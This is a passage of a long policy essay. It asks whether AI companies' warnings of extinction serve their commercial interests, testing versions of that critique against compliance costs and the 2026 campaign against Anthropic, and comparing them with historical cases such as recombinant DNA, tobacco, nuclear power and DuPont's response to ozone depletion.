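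Two AI researchers agreed. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he was attacking proposals to license AI developers, such as the one Altman had put to the Senate in May 2023. Business Insider (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also criticised people who claimed AI could cause extinction.

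Each version makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Version | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Officials weaken a rule after a company presses them with forecasts of growth or of a race with China | Officials accept the forecasts and pass the rule anyway |
| Sales | Customers or investors pay more after a firm warns of danger | The firms that sell the most play the danger down |
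| Distraction | Journalists, legislators or funders neglect present harms when they hear more about extinction | They pay more attention to both |
| Entry-barrier | A large firm asks for a costly rule and resists an exemption for small developers | Large firms oppose the rule, or ask for the exemption themselves |
| Recruitment | Worried researchers join the firms and speed up their products | Worried researchers stay independent, or join and then restrain the firms |
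| Authority | Officials who cite the danger let the firms test their own models and set the standards | Officials who cite the danger hire their own testers, who can overrule the firms |

The exemption version predicts light rules and the entry-barrier version predicts strict ones. A company could want both, such as a licence that keeps out newcomers and protection from lawsuits. But a critic who counts every law, lax or strict, as a victory for the firms hasn't tested either version. Vertesi and colleagues run into this problem when they argue that the firms gain from taking part in either regulation or deregulation, and that even attention to biased algorithms or to suicides involving chatbots ends up serving the industry. They also name policies they think would hurt the industry, including tougher antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains, and a government could test this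 by adopting them.

### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

If a safety law cost every AI developer $5 million a year for auditors, lawyers and security staff, a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that on compliance. A firm with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% and might well close.

The large firm might even gain from the law. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, taking $10 million in sales from rivals would cover the cost. That is a thousandth of its revenue, so its executives could support the law for commercial reasons, whether or not it made anyone safer.

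An exemption reverses this result. If legislators exempt every firm with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays $5 million, which puts the large firm at a slight disadvantage. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would still suddenly owe about 1% of it, but this is far less than 25%, and legislators can phase the duties in.

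Some laws and proposals instead set the threshold by computing power, covering only models whose training took more than a certain number of calculations. This exempts the many start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but not a start-up with few customers and rich investors that trains a very large model of its own. Revenue is a poor guide to what such a firm can afford. If it spends $500 million on training, a law that costs $5 million to comply with adds 1% to that bill, so the cost of computers keeps out far more rivals than the law does.

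A fixed threshold also covers more firms over time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) warned that today's most advanced models soon become ordinary, so a threshold designed for the leaders will eventually apply to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, for example, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $17 million in five years. Legislators could avoid covering these smaller firms by raising the threshold regularly. Ball would prefer to regulate the leading companies themselves, partly because some thresholds had already failed to cover new reasoning models that were plainly among the most advanced.

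Real compliance costs are hard to estimate. City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that AI rules "raise fixed costs" and so protect incumbents. It cited the economist Will Rinehart, who put the cost of complying with existing rules at between $4 billion and $177 billion, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion. He also estimated that a single proposed federal reporting rule would take each business up to 1,140 hours. At $200 an hour, that comes to $228,000, or about 1% of revenue for the $20 million firm. But the rule would have applied only to developers above a very high computing threshold, so few small firms would have had to file a report.

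Open-source developers have a different problem, which an exemption for small firms doesn't solve. Ball notes that a developer often can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, and that users can remove its safeguards. If a law requires monitoring, a large open-source developer may be unable to comply however much it spends, while a competitor that keeps its model on its own servers can comply easily. This is the best reason to take Ng and LeCun seriously, and to examine what a bill requires as closely as its thresholds.

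### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how the same rule can attract two different groups of supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who did.

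Andreessen (2023) applied the model to AI in an essay that June. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are companies that expect to profit from regulation. He draws an analogy to national Prohibition, which made gangsters rich. The analogy is imperfect because bootleggers made money by breaking the law, while the large AI firms would make theirs by holding a licence, like a shop with the only liquor permit in town. Andreessen's firm declined to give examples when Confino asked which "big companies" he meant, so nobody could check whether those companies had lobbied for a licensing law.

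Yandle's two groups may want the same rule but care about different parts of it. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, pushing new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the East, where much of the coal was high-sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West. A cheaper rule could have cut pollution as much by letting power companies choose between scrubbers and cleaner coal, but it would not have helped the eastern mines. Someone looking for bootleggers in AI policy should therefore examine the details that help one kind of firm without improving safety.

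Sincere supporters, the Baptists, will sometimes notice those details themselves. In October 2026, a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic leaked. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company's head of federal affairs defended the draft, but Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, remained unhappy (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

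Yandle separated the believers from the profiteers, but one person can be both. Amodei may fear AI and also own part of a company that would benefit from a particular law. In such cases, an observer can use Yandle's model to decide what to look for in the law, but not to determine which motive came first.

### What the critics want

The critics agree that warnings help large firms, but they recommend conflicting policies. Müller and Spielkamp want companies and governments to assess how AI affects people's basic rights, and they want stronger democratic control. Andreessen wants much less control. *Why AI will save the world*, the same June essay, calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk" and concludes that big companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, so long as the government does not protect them from competitors. The AI Now Institute sees that argument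 about China as a standard way for the industry to escape regulation. Ng took a position in between, rejecting licences but supporting "thoughtful regulation".

Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which employed LeCun and was giving away its models. Mistral also releases models that anyone can download. Shortly before Mistral complained about decisions made behind closed doors, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ranked it last and given failing grades to it, xAI and DeepSeek. Mistral replied that the method penalised open-source developers. If so, an organisation that campaigns against the large firms could have helped some of them without meaning to.

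The non-profit critics don't sell AI, but they compete for grants and officials' attention with people who study the risk of human extinction. Yandle's model applies to opponents of regulation as much as to its supporters, because sincere believers in open science and investors in unregulated start-ups can oppose the same bill.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the warnings point out that a speaker can benefit from a claim that is true and that he believes. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a company's gain as proof of a lie. It is a much weaker reply to the distraction, recruitment and authority versions of the argument, which apply equally if every speaker is sincere. A frightened scientist, for example, could take up an official's whole week as easily as a cynical one. Vertesi and colleagues say that well-intentioned people create some of the decoys.

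The warnings are also older than the firms, so the companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Vertesi and colleagues trace the modern argument to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom around 2000. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

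But the same history also supports the recruitment version. Altman helped found OpenAI within a year of writing that, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they thought it took the danger too lightly. The AI Now Institute even says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. People can also use an old idea for a new purpose. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years when he signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same month.

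Many people who give the warnings have no stake in the firms, and Bengio is the usual example. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause extinction. By contrast, all 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by late July worked for leading AI companies, 533 of them for Anthropic. Outsiders like Bengio make it hard to believe that commercial interest explains the warnings in general. The warnings can still help the firms in the way Vinsel describes, and resigning on principle doesn't undo a researcher's earlier work.

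Another reply applies only to the entry-barrier version. Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. His only support is a footnote citing the lawyer Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew by working around antitrust law. That is thin evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and Altman's licensing proposal is at least one exception. Even so, the reply affects how likely the entry-barrier version is, because it is unusual for a company in this industry to ask for regulation.

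Ball thinks an AI regulator would face a greater threat from incumbents outside the AI industry. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies could press it to slow down software that competes with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check the software's work. Stigler's theory applies here too, with the AI firms as the newcomers. Ball proposes letting private bodies certify AI developers, which would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Someone who believes the exemption version would want to know how hard the certificate was to get.

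Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, answered the sales version of the argument more directly. He reasoned that if talk of extinction sold products, the companies that sell the most should be talking about it. In December 2024 he compiled what the heads of the world's most valuable technology companies had said. Only Musk had plainly said that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried", and Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, while his company's value rose about eightfold in two years to $3.4 trillion.

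Lovely also retells a story from *Genius Makers*, a history of AI by the reporter Cade Metz. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought LeCun and other researchers for support. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think Facebook's work on AI was dangerous. So at least one technology executive believed that warnings were bad for business.

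This is good evidence against the sales version as a description of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main product is AI and whose leaders did give the warnings. Lovely noticed that Altman had played down extinction as his company approached profitability, which seems odd if fear was good for sales. A reader replied that Altman might have used fear to raise money and attract staff, then dropped it once he needed customers. Lovely granted this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Both accounts fit the dates, so only private records from OpenAI's early years could settle which is right.

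### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

By late 2026, some of the people who had done most to publicise the risk of extinction were campaigning against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. Its signatories said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day.

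The signatories rarely agree about AI. They included Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned of extinction for decades, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who attacks the ideas behind such warnings. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, also signed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

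According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. They also said the company had weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Defenders of the warnings can fairly cite this as proof that prominent warners don't work for the firms. But the signatories also endorsed several versions of the critics' argument, at least about Anthropic. They accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", which combines the sales and recruitment versions, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, which usually disagrees with the Center for AI Safety about extinction, had already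 made a similar complaint. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used as marketing.

Their agreement is some evidence, because people who fear extinction have no obvious reason to invent the claim that fear is used as a sales technique. Some signatories did have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-source models. Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle whether warnings work as marketing. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but those investors could also see a fast-growing business. American law requires a company to disclose serious risks when it sells shares, so a warning in its prospectus is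 poor evidence of marketing.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Unlike Kayser-Bril, who alleged duplicity, Hendrycks was accusing Anthropic's leaders of believing their own argument for being in charge. If Hendrycks is right, evidence that Amodei means what he says would not clear the company.

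## Who gained control when biologists warned about recombinant DNA?

In the 1970s a group of biologists warned that their own experiments might spread cancer or untreatable infections, and then helped write the safety rules for those experiments. Their case is the closest precedent for AI developers who warn of extinction and advise on AI law. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting up DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They can put this DNA into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides and may make the protein the DNA encodes.

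### The SV40 experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to insert the virus's genes into a strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows quickly and easily in the laboratory. Other strains live in the human gut.

That June, Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria with tumour genes could escape and settle in people. The historian Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first but consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment by the winter. Mertz had already decided to drop it. Her worries went beyond cancer, because she thought society, not scientists, should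 decide whether a discovery was to its benefit.

Millions of people had already been exposed to SV40 through contaminated polio vaccine. About a hundred scientists met in January 1973 to discuss tumour viruses, and they found no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates. At that meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that those who died could easily be people with no connection to the research.

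### The moratorium

Few laboratories could make recombinant DNA until 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler way to make and copy it. Boyer described their work at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy turned to Paul Berg. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), researchers kept calling him for materials to do "some kind of horror experiment", and he found they had not thought about the risks.

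In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, to draw up guidelines.

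Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter from Berg's committee. Cohen had a professional reason to get involved, according to an earlier history that Fredrickson (1991) draws on in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He had learned that the committee included nobody from his specialty, feared it would single out his work, and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then asked him to sign.

The signatories had no power to enforce the moratorium, but scientists observed it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun. Research funders in Britain and France imposed similar limits. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) mentions a commercial supplier that shipped its enzymes with a notice that buyers should not use them for the postponed experiments.

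### The Asilomar conference

Berg drew up the guest list for a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, a retreat on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Most of the scientists worked for universities or public laboratories. The organisers expected large-scale industrial production to be the most hazardous use of recombinant DNA, so they also invited a few scientists from companies such as General Electric and Merck. Hardly any of the participants had handled dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had, later called the group "a bunch of innocents abroad".

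David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons. He thought ethics and politics would get in the way of a technical discussion. The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but left him out when he proposed to talk about eugenics and about who controlled research. They did invite Jonathan Beckwith of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, but he couldn't come and they declined the junior colleague he suggested. The group said in an open letter, which the conference never formally discussed, that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own.

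For three days the scientists argued about risks that nobody could measure. On the last evening the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron said that weighing risks against benefits was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin said that anyone hurt by an experiment might sue the scientists, and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that these talks made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

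The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and the participants approved it the next day with four or five votes against. Watson voted no because he now thought the moratorium was a mistake, and Cohen because he had not seen the final wording. The statement ended the moratorium for most experiments and matched precautions to risk. The safest work would need little more than laboratory coats and disinfectant, while the riskiest would need airlocks and showers. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, an idea the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed. The statement ruled out a few kinds of experiment for the time being.

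### The NIH guidelines and Cambridge

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference but took another sixteen months to write full guidelines. Many biologists considered its summer 1975 draft weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg protested, 48 biologists signed a joint letter, and the committee tightened the draft in December. These protests count against the cynical view that biologists issued the warnings mainly to gain control and escape restrictions, since people with that motive don't usually complain that a draft is too lax.

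Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in July 1975, had no legal power to regulate laboratories, but he could withhold the grants that most of the researchers depended on. The agency was therefore both funding the research and policing it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought this was an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson consulted a second committee that included ethicists, students and a judge, and invited comments from environmental groups. But the guidelines he issued on 23 June 1976 largely followed the scientists' advice.

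On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked whether scientists might create a monster. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" Two weeks later the council called a three-month halt and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony.

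The Cambridge board, made up mostly of ordinary residents, then recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council agreed. In the most famous confrontation of the dispute, the board had reached much the same conclusion as the biologists, though other cities might have decided differently. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston biotechnology industry, adds that the council had turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

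### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for people who broke the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article from 1977, reported that his bill allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

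Fields reported at the time, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that six of Kennedy's eleven commissioners had to come from outside biology but could be physicists or doctors. Kennedy was therefore proposing to take control away from biologists, though not necessarily from scientists. Distillations is less exact in saying that most of the commissioners would have been nonscientists.

As cities started to write their own rules, many researchers asked Congress for uniform national ones. Fredrickson's staff drafted a modest bill, mainly to preempt local rules. Tougher bills soon replaced it, and researchers then worried that Congress would let states and cities set even stricter rules. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that some of the scientists who had first warned about the research were now working to block Kennedy's strictest provisions. They told him that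 new findings had convinced them the research could be done safely.

Some opponents were concerned about money. In August 1977 G. Willard Fornell wrote to Norman Latker, who managed patents for the NIH, about which agency should oversee the research. Fornell (1977) preferred the health department to Kennedy's commission because he expected the department to treat "the proprietary aspects of our programs" properly. He asked Latker to keep him informed so that "we can do our lobbying bit".

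Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill under pressure from scientists, and no other bill passed. Peterson attributes the outcome to divisions in Congress as well as to the lobbying. The evidence had also changed. In 1977, scientists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Because favorable evidence makes lobbying more effective, it is hard to say how much the lobbying and the evidence each contributed.

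The scientists had asked for guidelines instead of regulations since 1975, when they still thought the hazards might be serious. Later findings gave them a good reason to want looser rules, but they had wanted to keep writing the rules themselves all along.

### How large the hazards were

By February 1978 scientists had published more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. Berg drafted a new letter saying his assessment had "strikingly altered", but never published it. Biologists had also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of extra DNA that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium was less likely to make an animal protein by accident. The NIH loosened its guidelines in January 1979 and a year later put nearly all experiments in the least restrictive category.

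The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic germ. Careful laboratories and weakened bacteria may be part of the reason, but scientists went on to do vast numbers of experiments under light rules, so the hazards were probably small to begin with. The signatories of the 1974 letter truthfully said they did not know how dangerous the experiments were and asked for time to find out, so the letter was not hype.

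### Stanford's patent and the race for insulin

While biologists debated safety, some were also preparing to make money. In May 1974 the New York Times reported that Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into bacteria. The newspaper suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who licensed Stanford's inventions, read the article and persuaded a reluctant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied in November, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for a moratorium and three months before Asilomar.

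Yi reconstructs the dispute from letters. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to be inventors. Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. Berg knew about the application but worried that publicity might derail the discussion of safety. Most of the scientists at Asilomar did not know about it, and when Helling raised it with Cohen there, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen had told Stanford's lawyer that he would not profit personally and that he thought the money should go to a university rather than to private companies.

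In 1976 other scientists accused Cohen of trying to control their field. He replied that Stanford could use the patent to protect the public, by requiring companies that licensed it to follow the NIH guidelines. The danger had become an argument for letting one university decide who could use the technique. Stanford and the University of California eventually earned about $255 million from the patents.

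Boyer had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. The company raced several university teams to make insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in a rival laboratory at Boyer's university, cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for about another month before destroying them. A writer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory found that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

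The guidelines still influenced who won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Teams that wanted to clone the natural human gene needed a laboratory with the strictest containment, and very few existed. Genentech avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial gene, which the NIH did not restrict in the same way. It announced in 1978 that its bacteria had made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with it. Yi argues that another team might have won if not for Asilomar.

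This case is not much like the entry-barrier version of the argument about AI. Established drug companies had not asked for the strict rules, which helped Genentech, a two-year-old start-up, because it found a way around them. Yi gives no sign that Boyer had supported the rules for that reason.

### Self-government or a closed debate

Berg and Fredrickson saw the episode as responsible self-government that nearly went badly wrong. Fredrickson wrote that by restricting themselves, the scientists had "jeopardized the freedom" their work depended on. In 1977 Berg called the exercise "nightmarish and disastrous", though he grew prouder of it with age. They were right that scientists had restrained themselves, putting off promising experiments and later paying for safer laboratories. Modifying Berg's laboratory cost tens of thousands of dollars.

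Scientists' fear for scientific freedom seems exaggerated. Cambridge delayed the research by months, and Congress passed no law. Britain did give its regulators legal power over university, government and company laboratories, and a national advisory group judged experiments case by case. British biologists continued their research, and some European researchers later worked under similar rules. Kennedy's commission might have been clumsier, but the British example suggests that scientists could have continued their work under a law.

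The critics thought the scientists had used a warning to keep control. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy in 1982, objected to how the organisers of Asilomar chose the participants, limited the agenda and handled dissent. He would have brought in specialists in infectious disease, environmental groups and people concerned with workers' health. Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, described interest groups competing for control of a technology that affected research, public safety and patents.

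In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Benjamin Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha argued that the scientists at Asilomar had narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best, which left everyone else to defer to them. For example, the scientists planned for accidental escapes from a laboratory, but not for farmers deliberately planting modified crops. Many later fights were about those crops and who owned them. The scientists also decided to leave out weapons, which looks bad because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to develop biological weapons with genetic engineering.

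Fredrickson objected to judging Asilomar by later events, even those that helped his own side, such as the absence of accidents. By the same rule, critics can't hold the later quarrel over crops against the organisers. But some of the omitted questions were already familiar in 1975. Signer had been teaching students about eugenics and military uses for years, and Berg knew about the patent. The organisers chose to leave those subjects out, and the critics are right to hold them responsible.

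The critics are less convincing about what happened after Asilomar. The NIH opened its committee's meetings to the public, and in 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked it to add lay members. Fredrickson feared they would not understand the science, but he later supported the change because it calmed the political dispute. Hurlbut and his colleagues doubt that a few lay members affected policy. In Cambridge, at least, residents had real power and used it to add safeguards.

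The NIH and the scientists who advised it gained most of the control over safety, much as the authority version predicts. Two universities and a new company gained some control over the technique itself. The result is hard to call regulatory capture, though, because the hazards turned out to be small and the public probably lost little safety under the lighter rules.

### What carries over to AI

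The recombinant DNA case shows that sincere warnings can help the people who give them keep authority. Berg stopped his own experiment and protested when the draft guidelines were too weak, but he also fought to keep legislators from deciding how biologists should work. An AI executive's opposition to a safety bill therefore doesn't show that his warnings were false, though even sincere warnings don't give him a right to write the bill. The people who write the rules also decide which questions to leave out, and at Asilomar these included a patent involving two of the scientists who had given the warnings.

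But the differences are large. Most of the biologists were academics living on public grants, and the NIH could punish them by cutting off the money. AI companies pay for their own research, so no funder can enforce their voluntary commitments in this way. Peterson reports that some commentators think the Asilomar approach could work again only in a new field with few researchers and no commercial interests. Stanford's patent application suggests that even Asilomar barely met the condition of having no commercial interests.

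The biologists also observed their moratorium. No leading AI company stopped training its models after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause. The largest developers had competitors, investors and products on the market, whereas in 1974 Berg could reach much of his field through a letter in a few journals.

Biologists found through experiments that recombinant DNA posed little danger, and people sometimes cite the case as proof that scientists exaggerate new dangers. Many of those experiments used the same weakened strain of *E. coli*, which did not change while biologists studied it. AI developers, however, release more capable models every few months, so a reassuring test of one model is much weaker evidence that the next is safe.

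## Do industries usually play up their dangers or deny them?

Paul Berg and his colleagues had no product to sell when they warned about recombinant DNA. Companies usually deny that their products are dangerous, so AI executives who talk about extinction seem to be an exception. Kayser-Bril calls their strategy "radically new" and considers it duplicitous. One could as easily consider it sincere, because a company rarely criticizes its own product without a reason. Both readings assume that no earlier industry behaved this way. Tobacco and nuclear power companies almost never did, but DuPont and Philip Morris each accepted that a leading product was dangerous and then supported regulation.

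### Tobacco and nuclear power

In 1950 medical researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. The next year they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that they would gain more by funding science than by avoiding it, because they could publicize the scientists who doubted the link. The committee hired Robert Hockett, who had done similar work for sugar companies. The sugar industry had set up its own research foundation in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

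Lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so historians can compare what executives said publicly with what they told one another. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the industry's lobbying group on why companies denied that nicotine was addictive. The memo called addiction "the most potent weapon" a lawyer could have against them, since they could hardly defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. A 1989 planning document written for a large British company shows that tobacco firms knew their voluntary marketing codes didn't work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* says they promoted the codes anyway, to head off laws and keep their access to governments. In 2006 an American judge found that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law, and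 in May 2009 an appeals court agreed that they had lied "with intent to deceive".

Kayser-Bril writes that the nuclear industry "always minimized the risk" of catastrophe. The documents mostly support this, though some of the best evidence concerns the US Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency that both promoted and regulated reactors. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. In 1965, scientists reworked the study for larger reactors and raised the estimate to as many as 45,000, but the commission did not release the results until 1973. A later government study became famous for comparing the risk from reactors to that from meteorites. Regulators withdrew their endorsement of its summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

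But reactor makers did bring up the risk of catastrophe when it helped them, even while the industry was reassuring the public. Before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, they told legislators that they would not build nuclear plants unless the government limited their liability for a major accident. Congress set the limit at $560 million, although the 1957 study had estimated that property damage could reach $7 billion.

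### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes a response that resembled the tobacco companies'. DuPont helped pay for research, asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

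Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following summer DuPont's scientists calculated that growing production would cause significant losses of ozone, and in September 1986 the company changed its position. It said it still saw "no immediate hazard" from current emissions, but it supported a worldwide limit because nobody could say how much growth would be safe.

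DuPont also had commercial reasons to want a limit on CFCs. The United States had phased out most CFC sprays in the 1970s, which left manufacturers with too much capacity, and prices after inflation stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that while they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It wanted a treaty because the American restrictions on sprays had not applied to European producers and had caused American producers to lose about a fifth of the world market.

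Those European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted only limits that let their own output keep growing. Greenpeace later accused DuPont of having planned to control the replacement market. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* cites Mostafa Tolba, who had run the United Nations Environment Programme, as saying that the treaty gave chemical companies a chance to sell more profitable compounds. Years later, DuPont told Congress that it had acted voluntarily, based on the scientific consensus.

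The dates partly support both accounts. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new evidence clearly affected the timing, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. A manager at its British rival ICI was unimpressed by the announcement, because he thought it had been clear for some time that CFCs would end.

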